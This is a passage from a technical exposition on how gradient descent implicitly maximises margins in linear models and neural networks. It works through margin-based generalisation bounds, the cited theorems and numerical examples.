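Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument, because no finite weights minimise the loss. The standard theorem assumes the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector u gives every training example a positive margin, yᵢ u·xᵢ > 0. Overparameterised linear models usually meet this condition, even when the labels are random. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that when inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, a minimum-norm exact fit to the labels +1 and −1 exists with high probability, and any such fit separates the data.

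Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, first show that the weights must grow without bound. The loss on each example falls as its margin increases, and moving along u increases every margin, so the gradient is nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, so the weights must go to infinity.

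Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the solution ŵ of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

A support vector machine (SVM) finds this classifier by solving the problem directly. For a linear model, the normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖, so the largest possible normalised margin is 1/‖ŵ‖.

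### Why the direction tends to the maximum margin

When an example's margin z is large, the slope of the logistic loss is close to −e^(−z). Up to a constant, the update is therefore

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

This is again a combination of training inputs, but now the coefficients fall exponentially with the margin. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the combination.

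Soudry and colleagues' illustration uses the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images through the origin with label −1. A mirror image with the opposite label has the same effect on training as the original, so the calculation needs only the two positive points. If the weights are (5, 0), the margins are 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficients are 0.082 and 0.00055. The first point counts about 150 times as much as the second, and the update turns the weights towards (0.5, 1.5). If the weights were (10, 0), the first point would count about 22,000 times as much.

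The weight vector stops turning only when the two margins are equal, which happens along (1, 1). The two points then contribute equally to each update, and their sum also points along (1, 1), so the weights grow without changing direction. The normalised margin is 1.41 in this direction, compared with 0.5 along (1, 0). The coefficients of any other training points with larger margins vanish relative to these two.

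In general, the limiting direction is a linear combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the support vectors, which are the examples with the smallest margin. This property and the margin constraints together form the SVM problem's KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum. Because the problem is convex, a point that meets these conditions is the optimum.

The exponential also determines how fast the weights grow. If w is g times ŵ, each step increases g by an amount proportional to e^(−g), so g grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t. Soudry and colleagues proved that

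w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting point affects only the remainder, which becomes negligible beside log t. Unlike in regression, the limit is therefore the same from any start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the two results as parallel, with maximum margin selecting among separating directions as minimum norm does among exact fits.

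### Slow convergence and a rising test loss

The distance between the direction of w(t) and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, so a run of a thousand steps must continue to a million, and then to a trillion to halve it again. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved a rate of ln n / ln t for the exponential loss with a constant step size, and showed that this rate cannot be improved in n or t under those conditions. An aggressive step-size schedule improves the rate to 1/t.

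The growth of the weights can make the test loss misleading. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies a test example, the logistic loss on that example rises in proportion to log t, even while the share of misclassified examples falls. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
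|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by more than a quarter, so they recommend using the error to decide when to stop. The theorem does not cover this network, because all of its layers were being trained. Most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero. Ten times as much training after epoch 400 lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

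A similar theorem holds for data that are not separable. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018), Ji and Telgarsky split any dataset into a separable part and a remainder. Suppose, for example, that two clouds of points with opposite labels lie to the left and right of the vertical axis, and a few points with conflicting labels lie on the axis. The horizontal weight does not affect predictions for the points on the axis, so it grows without limit, as it would for separable data. The vertical weight converges to the finite value that best fits the conflicting labels.

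### Low test error does not have to wait for the maximum margin

A rate of 1/log t would make the theorem useless in practice if good predictions depended on reaching the maximum-margin direction. If all inputs have length at most 1 and the best normalised margin is γ = 0.01, this rate alone guarantees a positive margin on every example only after at least about e^(1/γ) ≈ 10⁴³ steps.

Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved that a good margin on most examples comes much earlier. The argument is simplest for gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss e^(−z):

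1. By time T the training loss ε is at most 1/(γ²T).
2. A vector of length log(1/ε)/γ in the maximum-margin direction has a loss of at most ε too. On a convex loss, gradient flow never moves away from a point whose loss is no higher than its own. The weights are therefore at most twice as long as this vector.
3. If the average loss is ε, at most a share p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. All the others have a margin above log(p/ε).

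Dividing the margin in step 3 by the length in step 2 shows that all but a share p of the examples have a normalised margin of at least

(γ/2) · log(p/ε) / log(1/ε).

For γ = 0.01 and T = 10⁸, the loss is at most 10⁻⁴. Setting p = 0.01 gives a margin of at least γ/4 on 99% of the examples.

Shamir then applied a margin bound to this result. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the test error at any time T is at most

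1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n).

The test error bound therefore falls during training until T is about n and does not rise afterwards. Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss have the same guarantee, but for stochastic gradient descent it applies to the average of the weights over training and to the expected error. The result requires a margin of γ on every input the source can produce, not only on the training set.

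In general, gradient descent cannot make faster progress on the margins. Shamir's example has a large group of points at (1, 0) and a small group at (−1/2, 3γ), all with label +1. The large group dominates the early gradient steps and makes the first weight positive, so the small group is misclassified. Gradient descent corrects this only after a number of steps proportional to 1/(pγ²), where p is the small group's share of the data.

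Gradient descent therefore needs only a fairly large margin on most examples to generalise, not the exact maximum-margin solution. It reaches such a margin long before its direction converges.

### Rademacher complexity of linear functions

The Rademacher complexity of a set F of functions on the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E is the average over these random signs. If F contains a single function, the signs cancel on average and R(F) is 0. If F can output every pattern of +1 and −1 on the data and nothing larger, some function always matches the signs and R(F) is 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds on test error in terms of this quantity.

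For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ and inputs of length at most B, the calculation has three steps.

1. The sum Σᵢ σᵢ w·xᵢ equals w·s, where s = Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. The best w points along s and has length Λ, so the maximum is Λ‖s‖.
2. The average of ‖s‖ is at most the square root of the average of ‖s‖².
3. Expanding ‖s‖² gives the squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖² and cross terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. The average of ‖s‖² is therefore Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nB².

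Dividing by n gives

R(F) ≤ ΛB/√n.

The bound shrinks with n because the random signs make the inputs partly cancel. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, the signed sum has an average length of at most 100 instead of 10,000. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for ten dimensions and ten million if the norms are the same.

### The margin bound

The next step converts this complexity into a bound on classification error. For a target margin γ, the margin loss of an example is 1 if its margin is zero or less, 0 if its margin is at least γ, and linear in between. This loss is never smaller than the classification error. By Talagrand's lemma, applying a function of slope at most k to the outputs multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most k. The margin loss has slope at most 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most ΛB/(γ√n).

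The result, as in IISc's *Margin based generalization bounds*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is a uniform convergence guarantee, since it covers every such w at once. It depends on Λ and γ only through the ratio Λ/γ, so doubling the weights and the target margin together leaves the bound unchanged.

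Suppose ΛB/γ = 10, every training example has a margin of at least γ, and the required confidence is 95%, so δ = 0.05.

| Training examples n | 2ΛB/(γ√n) | Confidence term | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.061 | 1.06 |
| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.21 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The bound is vacuous with 400 examples, and with 1,600 it still exceeds the 50% error of random guessing between two classes. With 10,000 it guarantees an error of at most about 21%, which is informative but probably far above the true error.

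A bound based on the number of dimensions is much looser than the margin bound when that number is large. Mohri gives such a bound for linear classifiers in N dimensions in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines*, with main term √(2(N+1) ln(en/(N+1))/n). With 10,000 examples and N = 9,999, that term is 1.41, so the bound is vacuous. Mohri also gives a version of the margin bound with a larger confidence term, which raises the 0.21 in the table to 0.24.

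To use the formula, we must choose Λ and γ before seeing the data, but the norm of the maximum-margin solution depends on the data. Worrell, in *Margin Theory*, therefore applies the bound to Λ = 2, 4, 8 and so on at once, dividing the allowed failure probability δ among them, and then uses the first value at least as large as the norm of the solution found. With the target margin set to 1, the main term becomes 4B‖ŵ‖/√n. This is twice what it would be if we knew the norm in advance, so the 0.20 in the table becomes 0.40.

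Maximum-margin classifiers also have a guarantee that does not use norms or uniform convergence. Worrell and Mohri both derive it by leaving out one training example at a time. Removing an example that is not a support vector does not change the separator, so the separator still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can cause errors, so the expected test error after training on n examples is at most the expected number of support vectors among n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1. If 10,000 examples have 200 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most about 2%. This bound can also be vacuous. For example, it is 100% when all the inputs are perpendicular to one another, because every example is then a support vector.

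### Joining the two halves

Suppose some weight vector w* gives a margin of at least 1 on every input the source can produce. It then does so on any training set. Since ŵ is the shortest vector that does so on the training set, ‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w*‖. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to ŵ, and Worrell's bound limits the test error of ŵ to about 4B‖w*‖/√n. The argument involves no explicit regularisation or limit on the number of weights.

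If B‖w*‖ = 10 and n = 10,000, this gives 0.40. The main term of Shamir's bound is (B‖w*‖)²/n, which is 0.01 before constants and logarithmic factors. It is smaller because it uses the fact that the classifier makes almost no training errors, which allows a bound that shrinks faster as n grows.

A linear model with enough dimensions can also fit random labels, but only with a small margin. For any weight vector of length 1, the smallest margin on the training set cannot exceed the average margin. With random labels, the expected value of the largest average margin that any such vector can achieve is exactly the Rademacher complexity, which is at most B/√n. With a margin γ of this size, the term 2B/(γ√n) is at least 2, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, random labels allow a margin of about 0.01 at best, compared with the 0.1 that gives a bound of 0.21.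 In linear models, the norm therefore distinguishes labels that follow a simple rule from labels that require memorisation.

Suppose the labels in a regression problem follow a rule w*·x exactly. Then w* fits the data exactly, so the minimum-norm exact fit has norm at most ‖w*‖. Gradient descent from zero therefore returns a linear function with norm at most ‖w*‖, and the set of such functions has Rademacher complexity at most ‖w*‖B/√n.

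The guarantee is useful only if ‖w*‖B is small compared with √n. Bach calculated the exact expected error for inputs whose d entries are independent standard normal variables. If the labels are w*·x plus noise of variance σ², the minimum-norm fit with d > n + 1 has an expected squared error, relative to the true rule, of

σ²n/(d − n − 1) + ‖w*‖²(d − n)/d.

For d < n − 1, gradient descent converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, whose error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). The table uses n = 100, ‖w*‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

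| Dimensions d | Error from noise | Error from the missing part of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.09 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The error peaks near d = n and then falls, which is double descent, but at 1,000 dimensions the model does barely better than predicting zero. The training inputs span only 100 of the 1,000 directions, and gradient descent from zero learns nothing about the other 900. The norm bound correctly gives no guarantee here, because the inputs have length about √1,000 ≈ 32, so B‖w*‖ exceeds √n = 10. Bach also reports that tuning explicit regularisation separately for each model size removes the peak.

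Noise weakens the argument because a model that fits the data exactly must also fit the noise, which increases the norm of its weights. Some linear models still generalise well despite fitting the noise, and norm bounds can fail to explain this.

### The loss, the algorithm and the choice of coordinates

The maximum-margin theorem depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss falls only like 1/z^b in the margin z, for some b > 0, its slope for an example with margin 2 is 2^(b+1) times smaller than for one with margin 1, and this ratio stays the same as the weights grow. The examples with the smallest margins therefore never completely dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues report that a follow-up paper, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), showed that gradient descent on such losses does not converge to the maximum-margin solution.

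The failure does not severely harm generalisation, since a fairly large margin is enough. Shamir proved that, with the loss 1/z, at least 90% of the examples have a normalised margin above γ/20 once the training loss is below 0.1.

Changing the algorithm can change the implicit bias. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, on a small dataset whose second coordinate they had multiplied by 20. After two million epochs, the classifier labelled every training example correctly but had not converged to the ℓ2 maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approached. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, did not change the bias. The bias also depends on how the model represents w. Vardi notes that gradient flow favours sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, which compute each entry of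 w as a product of several weights.

Whether the true rule has a small norm depends on the choice of coordinates. If we change the unit of the second coordinate in the earlier example, the input (1, 2) with label 5 becomes (1, 0.2). The data contain the same information, but the minimum-norm fit changes from (1, 2) to (4.81, 0.96), and its prediction for the input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 4.81. The new prediction is much better if the true rule is y = 5x₁, which gives 5, but much worse if the label depends only on the second coordinate, in which case the correct value is 0. Gradient descent has the same ℓ2 bias in both cases, so whether that bias helps depends on how well the input representation matches the rule.

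## Carrying the argument over to neural networks

Both halves of the argument for linear models have counterparts for neural networks, but each is weaker. Training raises the normalised margin without necessarily reaching its maximum, and the generalisation bounds multiply the norms of all the layers, which usually gives an enormous number.

### Why the normalised margin keeps rising

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power L of the weights. Their simplest case uses the exponential loss, summed over the training examples:

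S = Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ), where qᵢ = yᵢ f_θ(xᵢ) is the margin of example i.

The logistic loss and its multi-class version give the same results. The theorem applies once S falls below 1. Every term in the sum is then below 1, so every margin is positive and the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The theorem does not explain how training reaches that point.

The smallest margin is awkward to track, because different examples have it at different times. Lyu and Li replace it with log(1/S), which is slightly smaller. If three examples have margins 3, 4 and 6, then S = 0.071 and log(1/S) = 2.65. With n examples, log(1/S) is at most log n below the smallest margin. The smoothed normalised margin is

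γ̃ = log(1/S) / ‖θ‖^L.

It differs from the true normalised margin by at most log n/‖θ‖^L, which vanishes as the weights grow.

The proof that γ̃ never decreases under gradient flow has four steps. Let r = ‖θ‖, u be the speed at which the weights move away from the origin, and s be the speed at which they move perpendicular to θ.

1. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies qᵢ by c^L. Differentiating this at c = 1 gives θ·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ.
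2. Gradient flow moves the weights along Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, so r·u = θ·dθ/dt = L Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ) qᵢ. Every qᵢ is at least log(1/S), so r·u ≥ L·S·log(1/S).
3. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, u² + s².
4. The relative growth rate of log(1/S) is therefore (u² + s²)/(S log(1/S)). By step 2, this is at least L(u² + s²)/(r·u), which equals L·u/r + L·s²/(r·u). The relative growth rate of r^L is L·u/r. The difference between them is the relative growth rate of γ̃, which is at least L·s²/(r·u).

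This quantity is never negative. Moving straight outwards leaves the true normalised margin unchanged, and any sideways movement makes the smoothed margin rise.

For ordinary gradient descent, Lyu and Li assume a sufficiently small step size and a network that is twice differentiable in its weights. The second assumption excludes ReLU networks, for which their result covers only gradient flow, but it allows units that output the ReLU raised to a power greater than 2.

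The theorem describes a very slow process, in which the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L). Doubling the norm in a ten-layer network therefore multiplies log t by 1,024. At this rate, a network trained for 1,000 steps would need about 10³⁰⁷² steps to double its norm.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant step size, and the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover.

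### From a rising margin to a KKT point

The normalised margin γ̃ cannot exceed the largest margin that weights of length 1 can produce, so it converges. If we measure time by log r, log γ̃ grows at a rate of at least L times the squared turning speed of the weights, by the inequality in step 4. The integral of the squared turning speed over log r is therefore finite, so there are arbitrarily late moments at which the weights hardly turn.

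At such a moment the update is nearly parallel to the weights, so θ is nearly proportional to Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ. As in a linear model, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate this sum. After rescaling the weights so that the smallest margin is 1, Lyu and Li obtain in the limit the KKT conditions of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f_θ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

These conditions require the weights to be a combination of the gradients ∇qᵢ with non-negative coefficients, and only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have a non-zero coefficient. In a linear model, ∇qᵢ is yᵢxᵢ, so these examples are the support vectors.

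The direction may never settle, even if the squared turning speed has a finite total over time. For example, if the turning speed at time z = log r is 1/z, its square has a finite total, but the total distance turned grows like log z, without limit. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction of gradient flow circles forever.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights converges in networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The functions these networks compute cannot oscillate endlessly, so the direction travels only a finite distance. The normalised margin of every training example also converges. The proof assumes that training reaches a small enough loss, but makes no other assumption about the network's width or initial weights.

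Ji and Telgarsky also plotted the margins of all the CIFAR training images during training. The margins settled both in an AlexNet they had modified to be homogeneous and in a standard DenseNet, which has skip connections and bias terms and which the theorem does not cover.

There is indirect evidence that trained networks roughly satisfy the condition on the weights. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) used this condition to detect which images a network had been trained on. The method expressed the network's weights as a combination of the margin gradients of many candidate images, and the true training images tended to receive larger coefficients. It also worked on networks that are not homogeneous. These results support the claim that training ends near a KKT point, but not the claim that the point has a small norm.

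### A KKT point need not be an optimum

Maximizing the margin is not a convex problem for a network, as it is for a linear model, so the KKT conditions no longer guarantee the maximum margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) describes a very small ReLU network in which gradient flow ends at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

Their network has two inputs and two hidden units, f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x). The training inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. Suppose that at the start unit 1 has a positive output weight and is active on both inputs (w₁·x > 0), while unit 2 is active on neither. The gradient for unit 2 is then zero, so its weights never change and unit 1 has to fit both examples alone. It gives them equal outputs only if w₁ points straight up, midway between them.

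After rescaling to a smallest margin of 1, the limit has w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2. Unit 2 has zero weights in the limit because its weights become negligible relative to those of unit 1, which keep growing. The network outputs 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1 on both inputs, and ‖θ‖² is 8. The smallest possible ‖θ‖² for this margin is 3.88, reached by using one unit for each input, with each unit pointing along its own input and inactive on the other.

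A small change improves on the KKT point. If w₁ moves from (0, 2) to (0.01, 1.96), the output stays at 1 on the first input and drops to 0.96 on the second. Unit 2 can supply the missing 0.04 with small weights, and ‖θ‖² falls from 8 to 7.92. Gradient flow cannot make this change because unit 2 is inactive on both examples and receives no gradient.

The loss in margin has no upper limit. If the second coordinate of both inputs is 0.01 instead of 1/4, unit 1 needs ‖θ‖² = 200, while two units need only about 4.

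How often this happens depends on the network and the data. With random initial directions, a unit has about an 8% chance of being active on both inputs and the same chance of being inactive on both, so a network with two units has about a 0.6% chance of starting in the bad arrangement. The example shows that the general theorem cannot guarantee a small norm, but it does not prove that typical training ends far from the maximum margin.

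Vardi and colleagues also worked out which guarantees hold for other networks. In the table, a linear network has no activation functions, and each hidden unit in a diagonal network receives input from only one unit in the layer below.

| Network | Limit of gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit with zero weights | Global optimum |
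| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| ReLU, two layers, without that condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Convolutional, two layers, linear or ReLU | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal, three or more layers, linear or ReLU | Possibly not even a local optimum |

In diagonal networks, gradient descent can fail to find the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm because of symmetry. With three layers, the single input (1, 1) and all weights starting at 1, both coordinates grow at the same rate and contribute equally to the output. A margin of 1 then requires ‖θ‖² = 3.78, while using only one coordinate requires 3. In linear networks, at least, each layer has the smallest norm possible given the others, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once.

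### Very wide two-layer networks

The two-unit example fails because neither unit is active on just one of the inputs. A wide network with random initial weights almost always has a unit that is.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks whose initial units point in every direction. They proved that if training converges in direction, it converges to the function with the largest margin among all functions whose variation norm, the ℓ1 form of the norm that Bach studied, is at most 1.

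This result has several conditions:

- The convergence of the direction is an assumption, and proving it is an open problem.
- The proof needs a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ReLU itself, Chizat and Bach give a partial result with an assumption that they consider "arguably too strong".
- The initial units must cover all directions. If they all start out identical, they stay identical, and the limit is usually not optimal.
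- The theorem gives no rate, so it does not show how wide the network must be or how long training must last.

Training only the output layer leads to a different solution, the maximum-margin classifier of a kernel method. The size of the initial weights also affects the solution early in training. When Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network from very large random weights, it first approached the maximum-margin classifier for a kernel and only later the one for the variation norm. Stopping early would have given a solution with a different bias.

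This is one of the few cases in which a theorem about training leads all the way to a bound on test error. Suppose the classes are well separated in some r of the d input dimensions. Let Δ be the distance between the classes after projecting the data onto those dimensions, and let R be the largest length of an input. The main term of the bound for the maximum-margin classifier is then roughly

C · (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n,

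where C depends on r. The kernel classifier has the same form of bound with d in place of r.

Chizat and Bach tested this on data with up to 15 input dimensions, two of them relevant. A ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units had lower test error when they trained both layers than when they trained only the output layer. With 15 dimensions, R/Δ is about 15, and R/Δ raised to the power in the bound is about 900 for the variation norm and about 5 × 10¹⁰ for the kernel. They used 256 training examples, so the main term for the variation norm is about 900C/√256, or 60C. The theory correctly predicts which method does better, but the bound is too large to predict the error unless C is very small.

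### Skip connections and other non-homogeneous networks

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the margin theorem to networks that are nearly so. Their two main conditions are easiest to see in the small network

f(x) = v·max(0, u·x) + u·x,

where the second term is a skip connection. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by c.

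The first condition, near-homogeneity, requires the part of the output that scales differently to grow more slowly than the main part (the first term in the example) as the weights grow. The second, strong separability, requires the training loss at some point to become very small relative to the size of this remaining part. Every margin must then exceed the most that the remaining part could contribute.

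Under these conditions, a modified normalised margin increases throughout the rest of training and the direction of the weights converges. The limit is a KKT point if the network is also continuously differentiable in its weights. This requirement excludes the ReLU but allows smooth alternatives. The results for gradient descent hold for any fixed step size, provided the loss has become small enough for that step size.

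The theorem covers bias terms, smooth activations such as GELU, and ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it does not apply to the standard transformer.

The limiting problem also applies only to what remains of the network after dividing its output by the leading power of c and letting c go to infinity. In the small example, this removes the skip connection, and in a ResNet it leaves only the longest path through the layers. Because the norm grows so slowly, real training may stop long before the skip connections become negligible, and the KKT point then describes a network rather different from the trained one.

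### Bounds based on the norms of the layers

The second half of the argument needs a bound on the complexity of networks with small weights. Such bounds use two norms of a layer's weight matrix W. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the layers. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 10 and spectral norm 1.

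Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks by removing one layer at a time. The best way for a layer of Frobenius norm M to fit random signs is to put all its weight on the one unit that already fits them best, which multiplies the complexity by at most M. Removing the ReLU costs a further factor of 2. Repeating this until only a linear model remains gives

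R ≤ 2^(L−1) · B · ∏‖W_l‖_F / √n,

where L is the number of layers, B is the largest length of an input and ∏ multiplies over the layers. The width of the network does not appear, but the factor 2^(L−1) grows exponentially with depth.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced that factor to about √L. They applied the same argument to the exponential of the fit to the random signs and took the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then multiply inside the logarithm, and the logarithm of 2^L is only 0.69L. Their bound is

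R ≤ (√(1.39·L) + 1) · B · ∏‖W_l‖_F / √n.

For ten layers, the factor in front is 4.7 instead of 512. Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) instead used the product of spectral norms, multiplied by a correction for how far each layer's weights are spread over its units. Another approach, PAC-Bayes, bounds the error by how much random noise the weights can tolerate.

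| Bound | Norms multiplied across layers | Explicit dependence on depth L | Explicit dependence on width h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | Frobenius | 2^(L−1) | None |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | √L | None |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | Spectral, with a correction for spread | At least L^(3/2) | Logarithmic |
| PAC-Bayes bound of 2017 | Spectral, with a correction for spread | At least L^(3/2) | √h |

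No norm is best for every network. If ten layers are all 100 × 100 identity matrices, the product of Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰, while the spectral bound has a factor of 100 × 10^(3/2), or about 3,200. If each layer has only one non-zero weight, the product of Frobenius norms equals the product of spectral norms, and the bound of Golowich and colleagues is smaller.

A better proof cannot remove the products, because Golowich and colleagues showed that some sets of networks with given Frobenius norms have a Rademacher complexity of at least a constant times B·∏‖W_l‖_F/√n. Their lower bound also shows that limiting only the spectral norms cannot give a bound independent of width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gets such a bound by limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest. However, for the linear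 predictors on which the proof builds, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm limit divided by the allowed error.

### How the two halves fit together

The margin theorem concerns the norm of all the weights, while the bounds use the product of layer norms. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means connects the two:

∏‖W_l‖_F ≤ (‖θ‖²/L)^(L/2).

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing another by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged, so we can always make the layer norms equal, and the two sides are then equal too. Gradient flow also evens out the norms, without any rescaling. Applying step 1 of the margin proof to one layer at a time shows that the squared norms of all the layers grow at the same rate, so the differences between them stay constant. Since the norms go to infinity, the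 ratios between them approach 1.

For classification, the complexity must also be divided by the margin, as in the linear case. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound without the weight norms would be invalid, because rescaling alone could shrink it. If q is the smallest training margin, the main term of the bound from Golowich and colleagues is

2(√(1.39·L) + 1) · B · ∏‖W_l‖_F / (q√n) ≤ 2(√(1.39·L) + 1) · B / (L^(L/2) · γ · √n),

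where γ = q/‖θ‖^L is the normalised margin. Training raises γ, so it lowers the bound. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of q/∏‖W_l‖_F also never falls once the loss is small enough, so the conclusion does not depend on the inequality.

The two halves of the argument therefore match exactly, which is the strongest theoretical support for the explanation. This establishes the direction in which the bound changes but not how large the bound is, and the margin may stop rising well below its maximum.

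### Ten layers of norm 5

Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 5. The product of the norms is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Let the inputs have length 1, let there be 50,000 training examples, and let every training margin be at least 10. The main term of the bound is

2 × 4.72 × 9.8 million / (10 × 224) ≈ 41,000.

The bound on test error is about 4.1 million percent. Reducing its main term to 0.5, the error of random guessing, would take about 340 trillion examples. The older factor of 512 would make the bound about a hundred times larger.

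The problem is the ratio of the product to the margin, not the 9.8 million itself, since halving all the weights would divide both the product and the margins by 1,024. The output of a network cannot exceed B·∏‖W_l‖, where ‖W_l‖ is the spectral norm. With 50,000 examples, the main term falls below 0.5 only if the smallest margin is at least about a twelfth of B·∏‖W_l‖_F.

Hardly any deep network can do this. If a layer stretches k directions equally and maps the rest to zero, its Frobenius norm is √k times its spectral norm. In a ten-layer network whose last layer has a single output and whose other nine layers each stretch just two directions equally, the product of Frobenius norms is 2^4.5, or about 23, times the product of spectral norms. The margin is therefore at most about 1/23 of B·∏‖W_l‖_F. The main term is then at least 0.95, so the bound is vacuous even for a network that passes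 only two features from layer to layer.

In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out that earlier norm-based bounds require about k^L examples for a network of L layers, each of rank k with equal stretching. They describe these bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". Their own bounds use the tendency of deep networks to develop low-rank weight matrices, and in the best case require about h·k·L² examples for layers of width h, ignoring logarithmic factors. For width 1,000, rank 10 and ten layers, this is a million examples, which is about a hundred times fewer than bounds based on the number of weights require but still more than most image datasets used in this field contain.

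*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improves the PAC-Bayes bounds by adding more random noise to the weights that the output is less sensitive to. Vardi considers it unclear whether margin-based bounds can ever be tight enough to describe networks used in practice. A bound far larger than the true test error can still be useful if the two rise and fall together, and whether they do has to be measured on trained networks.

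### Where the whole argument goes through

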